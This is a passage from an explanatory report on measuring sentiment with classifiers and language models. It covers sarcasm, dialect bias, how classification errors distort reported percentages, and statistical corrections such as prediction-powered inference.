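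*Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on a harder task, labelling each of 690 lines of television dialogue as sincere or as one of seven types of sarcasm, such as deadpan or self-deprecating. The best F1, averaged over the categories, was 0.37, while a trained person who labelled the lines independently reached 0.67. A company measuring sentiment rarely needs to know the type of sarcasm, so these scores understate how useful the models would be to it. But every model made one error that is still relevant, labelling a character's playful teasing of a friend about taking a walk down "Liars' Lane" as obnoxious sarcasm.

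These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 are likely to do better. But even a more capable model can't use a photograph or an earlier message that the monitoring software never collected.

### From detecting sarcasm to the right sentiment

Reversing the sentiment label whenever a detector finds sarcasm can create more errors than it corrects. If all 459 test tweets in iSarcasm had a positive or negative tone, and a literal reading were right for every sincere tweet and wrong for every sarcastic one, ignoring sarcasm would produce 87 errors. Reversing the labels of the tweets that the human readers flagged would fix 61 of these errors but spoil 50 correct labels, leaving 76 errors. Using the best program of the time instead, which flagged far too many tweets, would raise the total to about 241.

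When sarcasm is rarer, reversing labels introduces more errors for each one it fixes. If 6% of posts were sarcastic and the detector were as accurate as those readers, reversing labels would fix about 42 posts in every 1,000 and mislabel about 126.

A system can detect sarcasm correctly and still misidentify its target. In *CFMS*, models given extra training on the task identified the target in at most 53% of cases, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, without such training, did so in 83%. A monitoring system that makes this mistake could count a defence of a company as an attack on it.

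*Exploring Inflation-Related Public Discourse Relevant to Social Determinants of Health* (Zhang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues, 2026) quotes an X user who wrote that inflation had followed a worldwide pandemic and added, "Luckily, we're too smart to blame it on a human being". ChatGPT recognised the sarcasm. But the user seems to be mocking people who blame a politician, which reveals little about how the user feels about inflation, the sentiment the researchers wanted to measure.

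Across 200 posts, ChatGPT's sentiment labels matched the final human labels 57% of the time, compared with 33% for the lexicon SentiStrength. Sarcasm was only one source of difficulty, and the study doesn't report accuracy on sarcastic posts separately. The task was also hard for people, and all seven experts initially agreed on only 47 of the 200 posts. An organization choosing a model should therefore test how accurately it labels the sentiment of the organization's own sarcastic posts, since a high score for detecting sarcasm doesn't measure whether those labels are correct.

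### Why the errors lean one way

A classifier that takes words literally will probably tend to overstate how positive opinion is, because people more often use friendly words to criticise than hostile words to praise. If sarcasm produced as many false negatives as false positives, the errors might roughly cancel in a large total.

The errors may also cluster in time. If sarcasm echoes a disappointed hope, it should be most common after a failure or an unpopular decision, and a burst of it could raise a sentiment index just as opinion falls. There is little direct evidence for this. *Critical reflections on three popular computational linguistic approaches to examine Twitter discourses* (Heaton, Clos and colleagues, 2023) examines tweets about the algorithm that set school-leaving grades in England in August 2020. Public anger forced the government to abandon the results within four days.

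People reviewed 230 of the tweets and found that about 6% were sarcastic. The lexicon tool TextBlob scored 71.4% of those (about ten of fourteen) as positive. That supports the claim about direction, though on very few tweets. It doesn't show that the announcement increased sarcasm, because the study has no comparable figure for a popular decision or an ordinary week. A better test would have people label random samples of posts from before and after several popular and unpopular announcements.

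Errors can also depend on the background of the people who label the data. Oprea and Magdy (2020), in *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online*, collected tweets from 30 British women and 30 American men, all aged 25 to 34, and asked readers from different groups which were sarcastic. When readers who shared the British women's background labelled one of the women's tweets sarcastic, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 46% for American men over 45. A classifier trained on the second group's labels would learn to label many sincere tweets by young British women as sarcastic. The BESSTIE benchmark tests for related differences between varieties of English.

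### Supplying context and allowing doubt

Giving the classifier the thread is the most direct remedy. The thread would often matter, since a reply can be hard to understand without the message it answers, and 73% of the 9,695 posts in the inflation study were replies. But collecting threads and profiles costs more, particularly on platforms that charge for each post, and it means gathering more of users' personal information.

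More context does not always improve judgments of sarcasm. In the study of British and American tweets, Oprea and Magdy also asked readers to open each tweet on Twitter and look at the surrounding posts and the author's profile. Readers who shared the British women's background then found 72% of the women's sarcasm, up from 63%, but they also mistook more sincere tweets for sarcasm, and their F1 stayed at 0.64. The F1 of American men over 45 rose from 0.53 to 0.60. With context available, no group scored above 0.65 on either set of tweets. A language model may use this context differently from human readers.

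Better prompts can help too, but the effect depends on the model. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models*, Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert (2026) found that asking for step-by-step reasoning improved irony detection by up to 46% in the older Gemini 1.5 Flash, whereas worked examples suited GPT-4o-mini better. A new prompt can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In *Sarc7*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on deadpan sarcasm rose from 33% to 50% when it was told to compare the emotion of a line with the emotion of its context instead of reasoning step by step, but its accuracy on sincere lines fell from 91% to 66%. Since most posts are sincere, many organizations would be worse off with the new prompt.

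Analysts can also let the classifier label posts "uncertain". The inflation study allowed the labels "other" and "can't determine", which together made up about 16% of the final human labels. If analysts dropped these posts from the total and many were sarcastic complaints, the index would still look too favourable. Reporting a range is more honest. The experts marked 39% of the posts negative, so the negative share could be from 39% to about 55%, depending on what the unclear posts meant.

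People can then read a sample of the uncertain posts to narrow the range. *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (2020), a review of sentiment research, suggests asking them to pick the most and least sarcastic of four texts at a time, because comparing texts is easier than labeling each one sarcastic or not. Their answers rank the texts, but someone still has to decide where in the ranking sarcasm begins.

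## Dialects and varieties of a language

Sentiment classifiers are trained mostly on text in the standard variety of a language, the form that schools teach and newspapers print. Many people post in other varieties, such as regional dialects, Indian English or African American English, each with its own consistent grammar. A classifier can mislabel the tone of these posts even when their meaning is plain to anyone who speaks the variety.

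Researchers have also studied how language models judge people who write in a dialect and how well the models write in it. Both areas have real problems, but only misreading a writer's tone puts errors directly into a sentiment index.

### How a classifier misreads a variety

Grammar is one reason a program can score sentences with the same meaning differently across dialects. Speakers of African American English can use several negative words to express a single negation. A simple program that reverses a word's tone once for each negative word before it would score "he doesn't have any problems" as positive, because it reverses "problems" once. It would score "he ain't got no problems", which means the same thing, as negative, because it reverses "problems" twice.

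Language models don't follow a fixed rule, but they still predict dialect less well than standard English. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) measured the perplexity of 260 sentences in several varieties. Perplexity is higher when the wording is harder for a model to predict. Across ten models, average perplexity was 71 for standard American English, 195 for Nigerian Pidgin and 243 for African American English. A model can still interpret unexpected wording correctly, but such wording can reduce accuracy. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues found that rewriting multiple-choice questions in non-standard English lowered accuracy by up to 20%.

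The same words can differ in tone between communities. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, gives "not bad!" as an example of Australian praise. "You're a fool" is often banter among African Americans, but white readers may take it as an insult. Some African Americans use the n-word among themselves without hostility, so a classifier that always treats it as a slur will misread friendly posts.

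Some posts mix languages. A model misclassified the post "Bridge chori ho jaaega" ("the bridge will get stolen"), which combines an English noun with a Hindi verb phrase. Only "bridge" would appear in an English lexicon.

As with sarcasm, errors can also come from the people who label the data. For *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) had three African American speakers of the dialect and nine outsiders label 875 tweets from the Los Angeles area for seven emotions. In tweets with many dialect features, the outsiders saw more disgust than the speakers did, and the n-word influenced the outsiders' labels more. The better classifiers agreed more with the outsiders than with the speakers on joy, anger and disgust. If outsiders also label the test data, a classifier is scored as correct when it repeats their misreadings.

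### Tests on African American English

In 2018, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad conducted a well-known early audit of racial bias in sentiment programs. They ran 219 programs on sentences that differed only in a name or in a word for the person's gender. Many programs gave slightly but consistently different scores to sentences with names associated with African Americans and sentences with names associated with white Americans. The sentences were in standard English, so the audit did not test how the programs scored dialect.

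Hassan, Khattak and Seyyed-Kalantari (2025), in *Dialectic Preference Bias in Large Language Models*, asked three language models to classify the sentiment of texts in standard and African American English. The models tended to label the African American English texts negative more often, especially Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Hassan and colleagues call the study preliminary, and all three models date from 2024.

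*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used 17,479 tweets from accounts that an earlier project had identified as probably African American. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, rewrote each tweet in standard English, and six open models labelled both versions positive, negative or neutral. Gemma 3 gave the two versions different labels in 15% of the pairs, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 53%.

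Rewriting a tweet in the standard language can itself change its tone. To check for this, the researchers had Gemini translate the standard versions back into dialect. They kept only tweets for which native speakers judged the back-translation natural and a model gave it the same label as the original. The standard version of these tweets still got a different label in 13% to 48% of cases, depending on the model.

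These figures measure only inconsistency. If the rewriting preserved a text's tone but the label changed, at least one of the labels must be wrong. Without hand-labelled sentiment, the study can't show which one, or whether the mistakes make African American English look more negative. Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-R1, the two least consistent models, also changed many labels between the two dialect versions, so part of their inconsistency is unrelated to dialect.

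Dorn and colleagues provide better evidence about the direction of the errors, although they studied emotion rather than sentiment. For tweets with many dialect features, they used only the African American raters' labels. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly found anger in 25% of non-angry tweets with few dialect features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o-mini made this error less often, in about 12% of cases on average, but its rate was 2.8 times as high on dialect-heavy tweets as on the others. GPT-4o-mini also missed joy four times as often on dialect-heavy tweets. A classifier that overdetects anger and misses joy will probably make sentiment look too negative as well.

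Different people rated the two groups of tweets, which complicates the comparison. The African American raters found more emotion of most kinds, including anger, which should make a classifier's detections of anger look more accurate. The difference in raters therefore probably does not explain the rise in false detections of anger, though it may explain some of the joy that the classifiers missed. There were also few raters, and about a quarter of the dialect-heavy tweets had only one.

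### BESSTIE and national varieties of English

In *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) compared Australian, Indian and British English. They collected Google reviews of places in each country and comments from local forums on Reddit. They kept only two-star and four-star reviews, because one-star and five-star reviews were too easy to classify. For each variety, one native speaker labelled the texts as positive or negative and as sarcastic or not.

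Srirag and colleagues trained nine models on each variety and tested them on other texts from the same variety. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the two labels and the nine models.

| Task | Australian | Indian | British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment of Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Sarcasm in Reddit comments | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

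Indian English had the lowest score on every task. A shortage of training data can't explain the lower score on reviews, because the models were trained on 1,648 Indian reviews and only 946 Australian ones. Unreliable labels are also an unlikely explanation, because when a second person relabelled 50 texts from each variety, chance-corrected agreement on sentiment was slightly higher for Indian English (0.65) than for Australian English (0.61).

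The averages may still exaggerate the problem for an organization that chooses a good model. Qwen averaged 0.45 on the three sets of reviews, barely above the roughly 0.43 that a program would get by calling every review positive, so its training probably failed on at least one set. Mistral, the best model, averaged 0.91. Since no score can exceed 1, it must have scored at least 0.71 on the Indian reviews, compared with the nine-model average of 0.64.

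Srirag and colleagues also looked for dialect features in texts that Mistral had misclassified. They counted 97 in 90 Indian texts, including missing articles and the phrase "quantity is very very less", but only nine in 70 Australian texts. This is weak evidence that unfamiliar grammar causes errors, because they did not count features in the texts that Mistral classified correctly, and Indian English may have more of them throughout.

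ALTA's *Shared Task* (2026), a competition for systems that classify sentiment and sarcasm, uses only the Australian and British parts of BESSTIE. Its results therefore can't show whether newer systems have closed the gap for Indian English.

### Harsh judgments of the speaker

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts the matched-guise test, a linguistics method in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues gave 12 language models texts in African American or standard English and asked about the person who had written them. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy".

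The models associated the dialect with adjectives more negative than any stereotype of African Americans recorded in experiments with people, going back to 1933. For three of the older model families, the five strongest associations included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The models also matched dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs and chose the death penalty for them more often in hypothetical murder cases. When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4 used only positive adjectives.

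This is strong evidence of prejudice in those models, but it doesn't show that they misclassify sentiment. A model could correctly label both sentences about the dream as positive and still associate the first writer with laziness. The prejudice matters more in systems that assess people as well as texts, such as the threat monitoring that ICE wanted to buy.

Abdullah and Orji ran a similar test with housing decisions. They used 260 sentences, each with a version in standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English, and measured how likely ten open models were to describe the speaker with words such as "reliable" or "corrupt". When the speaker was a possible tenant, the models were about 20% more likely to choose a negative word for Nigerian Pidgin than for the same statement in standard American English. When the speaker was a possible neighbour,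 Pidgin more than doubled the probability of "foreign". The models chose fewer negative words for Nigerian Standard English than for standard American English, so an association with Nigeria does not by itself explain the results for Pidgin.

The effects were small, only modestly larger than those of a trivial change such as making the speaker like red instead of blue. For a possible roommate, Pidgin raised the probability of both "loud" and "quiet", which looks more like confusion than a consistent stereotype. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, although two native speakers checked them.

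The problem extends beyond English. AIhub's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025) reports that models including GPT-5 and Llama rated speakers of German dialects less favourably than speakers of Standard German. That finding also concerns ratings of speakers rather than the sentiment of text. Arabic is better suited to testing sentiment measurement because the ArSarcasm-v2 collection labels each tweet's sentiment, sarcasm and dialect, so researchers can calculate accuracy for each dialect.

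In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues tested 17 reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers during its training. Each model picked the better of two answers, first in standard English and then in a rule-based translation into African American English. Accuracy was 4 percentage points lower on average in the translation, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. Picking the better answer is a different task from classifying sentiment, so the 4-point drop does not measure error in sentiment classification.

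The study also shows that artificial dialect is a poor substitute for real posts in testing. On the machine-translated texts, all 17 models gave higher scores to standard English. On pairs of texts written by people, only six did, and nine gave significantly higher scores to African American English. However, the human-written texts had no question attached, which may have affected the scores.

### Dialect written by models

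Language models also write dialect inaccurately. Dunlap and McCoy (2026) asked three models for tweets in African American English and compared them with real ones in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*. Speakers use "be" for habits, so "He be doing too much" means that he is always doing too much. This use appeared about 44 times per 10,000 sentences in the real tweets and about four times in Llama 3's. When asked for life stories, the models often wrote about absent fathers, gangs and basketball.

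These mistakes affect a sentiment index only if someone uses the generated text to train or test a classifier. The result could then be wrong about tone as well as grammar. On VADER's scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o-mini's sentences averaged 0.26, while people's averaged 0.135. VADER may misread the dialect too, so the true difference is uncertain.

### Comparing groups and regions

Dialect errors do the most damage when an organization compares groups. A company that compares customers in Mumbai and Melbourne may partly be measuring how well its classifier handles each variety of English. At SpanEmo's error rates, a classifier could label 25% of one neighbourhood's tweets and 60% of another's as angry even if nobody in either was angry.

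Dorn and colleagues ran several classifiers on 2.7 million tweets and compared the results with census data. Predicted anger tended to be higher in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (a correlation of 0.27) and lower in those with more white residents (−0.51). The tweets were not all labelled by hand, so nobody can tell how much of this pattern is real. But in the same study, the classifiers often mislabelled dialect-heavy tweets as angry, so the correlations are poor evidence that one neighbourhood is angrier than another.

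A trend within a single region is safer, unless something such as a local controversy draws more dialect speakers into the discussion.

### How well the repairs work

Overall accuracy can hide a classifier's poor performance on dialect posts. If a classifier is right on 90% of standard posts but only 60% of dialect posts, and 5% of all posts are in dialect, its overall accuracy is still 88.5%. Reporting accuracy separately for each variety would show the difference.

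A random sample of 400 posts would contain only about 20 in that dialect, too few to calculate those separate figures reliably. Even with 50 texts that are not negative, a measured false-alarm rate of 25% could be off by about 12 points either way, and halving that margin takes 200. The analyst therefore has to collect extra posts in the dialect, which requires recognising them. When an Indian and a British rater tried to identify the variety of 300 texts for BESSTIE, their agreement was only 0.26. Location is easier to use, but people in the same city don't all write alike.

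The figures should also separate kinds of error. GPT-4o-mini's average results across all emotions in the Los Angeles study were almost the same on dialect-heavy tweets as on the whole sample, even though it more often detected anger where there was none and more often missed joy.

Speakers of the variety should label the texts, since outsiders may share the classifier's mistakes. Difficult texts need more than one speaker, because speakers can disagree. The African American raters in Los Angeles agreed well on anger (0.71) but less well on joy (0.50).

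Fine-tuning (further training on chosen texts) has had mixed results. In BESSTIE, it improved Mistral's scores on the variety used for training. For sentiment, the scores stayed fairly stable even when the training and test varieties differed, so much of the benefit may have come from training on the task rather than on the variety. For sarcasm, training on one variety made Mistral worse on the others.

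Dorn and colleagues also tested Latimer, a model based on GPT-4o-mini with further training on folk tales, oral histories and community publications. Its rate of false anger was 2.6 times as high on dialect-heavy tweets as on the others, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4o-mini. For missed joy, the ratio was 3.5, compared with 4 for GPT-4o-mini. Latimer's overall F1 was slightly lower, at 0.56 compared with 0.59. Adding examples with explanations by speakers of the dialect to the prompts hardly changed the F1 of any model.

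*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal calculations as it runs, moving them towards the pattern that dialect text normally produces. Steering raised the share of tweets that got the same label in both versions by 4 to 14 points, while fine-tuning raised it by at most 5. But the fine-tuning trained the models to continue text in the matching dialect, not to classify sentiment, so it was not a fair test of training on speakers' labels. More consistent labels are also not necessarily more accurate, because a model can give both versions the same wrong label.

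If the error rates still differ after these repairs, the organization can use each group's error rates to correct that group's figure. If it has too few labelled texts to estimate those rates, it should not publish the comparison.

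## How classification errors distort a percentage

If an organization knows how often its classifier misses negative posts and how often it wrongly labels other posts negative, it can estimate how far off a reported percentage is and can often correct it. The calculation covers only the collected posts, so it doesn't account for people who never post.

### The measured share

Let p be the true share of negative posts, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The classifier finds a share Se of the truly negative posts, which adds p × Se to the total. It also wrongly marks a share 1 − Sp of the other posts, which adds (1 − p) × (1 − Sp). The measured share, q, is the sum:

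q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

In the 1,000 posts of the first example, p was 0.30, Se was 0.80 and Sp was 0.90, so q = 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31. Collecting the terms that contain p gives a more useful form:

q = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × p

The first term, here 10%, is what the index would show if no post were negative. When the true share changes by one point, the index changes by the factor Se + Sp − 1, here 0.70 points. Unless the classifier is perfect, this factor is below 1, so the index understates every change.

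| True negative share | Measured share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 1% | 10.7% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 30% | 31% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 80% | 66% |

Misses and false alarms cancel at only one true share, (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp), which is one third in this example. The index is too high when the true share is below that point and too low when it is above. The company's 31% was nearly right because the true share happened to be close to one third. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to language models that grade other models' answers. Its example has 30% false alarms and 10% misses, so the errors cancel at a true share of 75%, and any lower true share is overestimated.

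False alarms matter most when the category is rare. Suppose 1% of posts are negative, and a classifier finds 80% of them with a specificity of 0.90. It marks 107 of every 1,000 posts as negative, and 99 of those are false alarms. Finding every negative post would still give a reported share of 10.9%, whereas raising specificity to 0.99 would lower it to 1.8%.

### Working back to the true share

Solving the formula for p gives the correction:

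p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The correction changes a measured 31% to 0.21 / 0.70 = 30%, and a measured 45% to 50%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who needed it for medical screening tests.

The two error rates must come from a hand-labelled sample, and a small sample can leave them very uncertain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. In a sample of 164 pairs with known answers, the model found 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly marked three of the other 94 as similar, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The researchers used these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs. If the model had marked 5% of a large set as similar, the correction would give 2.2%. If the sample had contained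 one false alarm instead of three, the correction would give 4.6%. A measured share below the false-alarm rate would produce a negative result, which the researchers replace with zero.

Dividing by Se + Sp − 1 also magnifies any error in q. When the divisor is 0.70, a one-point error becomes 1.4 points. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.60, the divisor would be 0.20 and the same error would become five points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds the correction unstable when this divisor is small.

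To estimate the error rates, people should label a random sample of the posts that the index covers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper on posts that break a platform's rules, warns that error rates from a set of texts chosen for convenience can make the correction wrong. A benchmark of clear-cut sentences is one such set. If the company took 0.95 for both rates from a benchmark, it would correct a reading of 45% to 44%, although the true share is 50%.

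### When the error rates change

Suppose the company makes an unpopular decision and the true negative share rises from 30% to 50%. Many critics respond with sarcasm, which the classifier often labels as positive, so sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.60.

| | Before | After, without sarcasm | After, with sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| True negative share | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
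| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Measured share | 31% | 45% | 35% |
| Corrected with the old rates | 30% | 50% | 36% |

A rise of 20 points shows up as a rise of four. Ordinary shrinkage accounts for six of the 16 missing points and the drop in sensitivity for the other ten. If sensitivity had fallen below 0.52, the index would have dropped below 31% and the company would have thought opinion had improved.

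Correcting with the old error rates barely helps. The new rates would give 0.25 / 0.50 = 50%, but the company can learn them only by having people label new posts. A random sample of 100 would put the negative share at about 50%, give or take ten points, which is precise enough to rule out 36%. A software update or a new slang term can also change the error rates, so checking a classifier only when the organization buys it isn't enough.

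### A false gap between groups

Error rates can also differ between groups at the same time, as they do for some dialects. Suppose 20% of the posts from each of two regions, A and B, are negative. The classifier's sensitivity is 0.85 in both regions, but its specificity is 0.95 in A and 0.80 in B.

- Region A: 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.21
- Region B: 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.33

The index shows a 12-point gap between regions whose posts are equally negative. A real gap can disappear in the same way. If 35% of the posts from region A were negative, the index would show 33% for both regions.

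Correcting each region's percentage with its own error rates gives 20% for both. Applying a single correction to both makes the comparison worse. If the regions supply equal numbers of posts, their combined specificity is 0.875, and using that value for both changes 21% and 33% to about 12% and 28%. The false gap grows from 12 points to more than 16.

### Why accurate labels can add up to a wrong total

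A classifier's accuracy on single posts depends on its total number of mistakes, while the error in the percentage it reports depends on the difference between false alarms and misses. A second classifier might raise no false alarms but find only 230 of the company's 300 negative posts. It would be more accurate than the first, mislabeling 70 posts out of 1,000 instead of 130. But it would report 23% negative when the truth is 30%, while the first classifier was off by only one point.

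*An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* (Jerzak, King and Strezhnev, 2022) warns that when texts are classified and the labels counted, the percentages can become more biased even as more texts get the right label. For example, *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) tested an older open language model, Flan-UL2, on a range of tasks. On two tasks with three categories each, its accuracy was nearly identical, at 40.3% and 39.8%, but the shares it produced were off by 10.6 percentage points on one and 24.7 on the other.

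Classification errors distort comparisons between groups most when they occur mainly in one group. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated medical notes about a drug's side effects, with a true effect of 1.0 on the paper's scale. Labels that were 85% accurate, with random errors, gave an estimate of 0.62. Labels that were 93.6% accurate but missed side effects mostly in patients who took the drug gave 0.37, and labels that were 93.8% accurate with the opposite fault gave 1.43.

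Collecting more posts doesn't remove these errors, just as it doesn't correct for unrepresentative posters. When the true share is 50% and the classifier's expected reading is 45%, a sample of 1,000 posts gives about 45%, with a margin of about three points. A million posts reduce the margin to 0.1 points but leave the five-point error unchanged. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues with labels that were 90% accurate, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 40% of the time.

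### Estimating the share directly

One way around the problem is to estimate the shares directly from the words in the whole collection instead of classifying individual posts, as Hopkins and King (2010) do in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*.

A single word shows the principle. Suppose people label a sample of posts, and "refund" appears in 40% of the negative ones and 5% of the others. The next month, it appears in 19% of all posts. If the word's use within each group hasn't changed, then

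0.19 = 0.40 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p)

and p is 0.14 / 0.35 = 40%. The calculation is the same as the correction above, with the word acting as a crude classifier whose sensitivity is 0.40 and specificity 0.95. Hopkins and King use many combinations of words instead of one. They measure how often each combination occurs in every hand-labelled category and in the unlabelled posts, find the mix of categories that best reproduces the unlabelled frequencies, and average the results over many random sets of words. They consider about 500 hand-labelled texts enough for most purposes, though rare categories need more.

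The method is attractive for tracking opinion because the labelled posts don't have to contain the same share of negative posts as the new ones. But it works only if people in each category keep using words as they did before. If the company started giving refunds automatically and only 30% of negative posts mentioned them, the word "refund" would appear in 15% of all posts, and the estimate would drop from 40% to 29% even though opinion hadn't changed.

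Jerzak and colleagues developed a later version for this kind of problem. In one of their examples, a researcher labels posts about a public figure once, then estimates each day's shares without labelling more. Their method gives more weight to labelled texts that resemble the new ones. It helps little when a new kind of complaint resembles nothing in the labelled sample.

### Measuring the error and subtracting it

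Prediction-powered inference keeps the classifier and uses a hand-labelled sample to measure its net error. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on all the posts and calculate the share it marks negative.
2. Have people label a random sample, and compare their negative share with the classifier's share for the same posts.
3. Subtract the difference from the overall figure.

Suppose the company has a very large number of posts, of which the classifier marks 31% negative. In a random sample of 400, it marks 124 and people mark 120. The classifier's share is one point too high, so the corrected figure is 30%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the 95% margin of error as

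1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the machine labels / N)

where n is the number of hand-labelled posts and N the number with only machine labels. Adding machine-labelled posts shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. In this example the margin would be about 3.5 points, compared with 4.5 if the company used the 400 human labels alone.

The method assumes that the labelled posts and the rest come from the same population. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, but a bad one widens the margin of error. When the true share is 30%, the original method is less precise than the hand labels alone if the classifier mislabels more than roughly 21% of posts. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting the weight given to the machine labels. If the machine labels are useless, their weight drops towards zero and the estimate relies on the hand labels.

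### Design-based supervised learning

Egami and colleagues designed their method for researchers who want to compare groups or relate the labels to other facts, as well as estimate a percentage. The analyst chooses posts for hand-labelling at random, with a known probability for each. A statistical model then learns to predict the human label from the machine's label and other information about the post. Every post gets an adjusted value:

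adjusted value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of selection

The second part applies only to posts that people labelled. Suppose people label 100 of 10,000 posts, so each post's probability of being labelled is 0.01. A post with a prediction of 0.2 that people label negative gets the value 0.2 + 0.8 / 0.01 = 80.2. That value makes no sense for a single post, but each labelled post represents 100 posts, and the average over all 10,000 is right apart from random error. The analyst can then use the adjusted values in a comparison or regression as if they were labels.

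For a plain percentage from a simple random sample, this method gives almost the same result as prediction-powered inference. Its advantage is that some posts can have a higher chance than others of being chosen for human labeling. An analyst could have people label one in ten posts from a dialect group and one in a hundred of the others, and dividing by those probabilities would correct for the uneven sampling.

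The method requires every post to have a known, nonzero chance of selection and all posts to be available when labelling starts, so it doesn't cover posts published later. On a misinformation task where Flan-UL2 was 77.6% accurate, the uncorrected share was off by 9.0 percentage points. With 100 hand labels, the method removed the bias, but a typical estimate was still off by 4.3 points because the sample was small. A typical estimate from the 100 hand labels alone would have been off by 5.0 points, so the machine labels helped only a little.

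### How many hand labels

The table uses the formulas to compare the methods on the company's classifier. It shows roughly how many randomly chosen posts people would have to label for a margin of three points, if the true share is 30% and machine labels are plentiful.

| Method | Hand labels needed |
|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 900 |
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | 970 |
| Prediction-powered inference, original version | 550 |
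| PPI++ or design-based supervised learning | 470 |

The correction with sensitivity and specificity does slightly worse than ignoring the classifier, because it uses the sample only to learn the error rates and discards the share of sampled posts that were negative, 30%. But an old sample stays useful when the true share changes, as Lee and colleagues argue. When negativity rose to 50% without sarcasm, this correction changed the classifier's 45% to the correct 50%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels would have subtracted one point and reported 44%. With sarcasm, both methods fail, reporting 36% and 34% respectively.

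An organization that tracks opinion every month could therefore reuse one sample for a while if it regularly labels enough new posts to check that the error rates have not changed. For a single important figure, a fresh sample is safer.

Some researchers are trying to do without hand labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines labels from at least three imperfect labellers, which can be people or models. Such methods usually have to assume something about how the labellers' mistakes are related. If every model labels the same sarcastic posts as praise, their agreement is weak evidence that the labels are correct. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, take the stricter view that valid measurement needs a sample with trusted labels.

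### How the choice of model changes the conclusion

Two analysts with the same posts can reach different results because they chose different models. Yang and Wang had eight language models relabel Russian state television news from an earlier study, which had found that officials were more likely to feature in good economic news than in bad. Some models reproduced the finding, but two, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B, reversed it. The published conclusion therefore depends on who or what labelled the news. Those two models were not necessarily wrong, since the original labels came from crowd workers, who also make mistakes.

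Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) report the largest test of this problem in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They took 37 labelling tasks from published research, including stance, ideology and hate speech, and collected 13 million labels from 18 models with several prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 comparisons, such as whether tweets that mention Trump are more likely to present content moderation as a problem. For each, they checked whether the machine and human labels led to the same conclusion.

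The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. GPT-4o's 31% is the average of two error rates. In 26% of the comparisons where human labels showed no statistically significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one. Where human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed or reversed it 36% of the time. Random labels would have led to a wrong conclusion 53% of the time, so the best models did much better than chance but were still far from reliable. On one task, a model with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

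An analyst who wants a particular answer can distort the result even more by choosing the model and prompt that produce it. Where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one in 94.4% of cases. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. These high rates are less surprising given that each task had at least 90 combinations to choose from. But even with only the seven strongest models, an analyst could find a false difference in 69.7% of cases.

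Baumann and colleagues found that adding examples or fuller instructions to the prompt made almost no difference to the risk once they had accounted for the task, the model and its accuracy. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that prompts with the same meaning can produce noticeably different labels, especially on tasks that call for interpretation.

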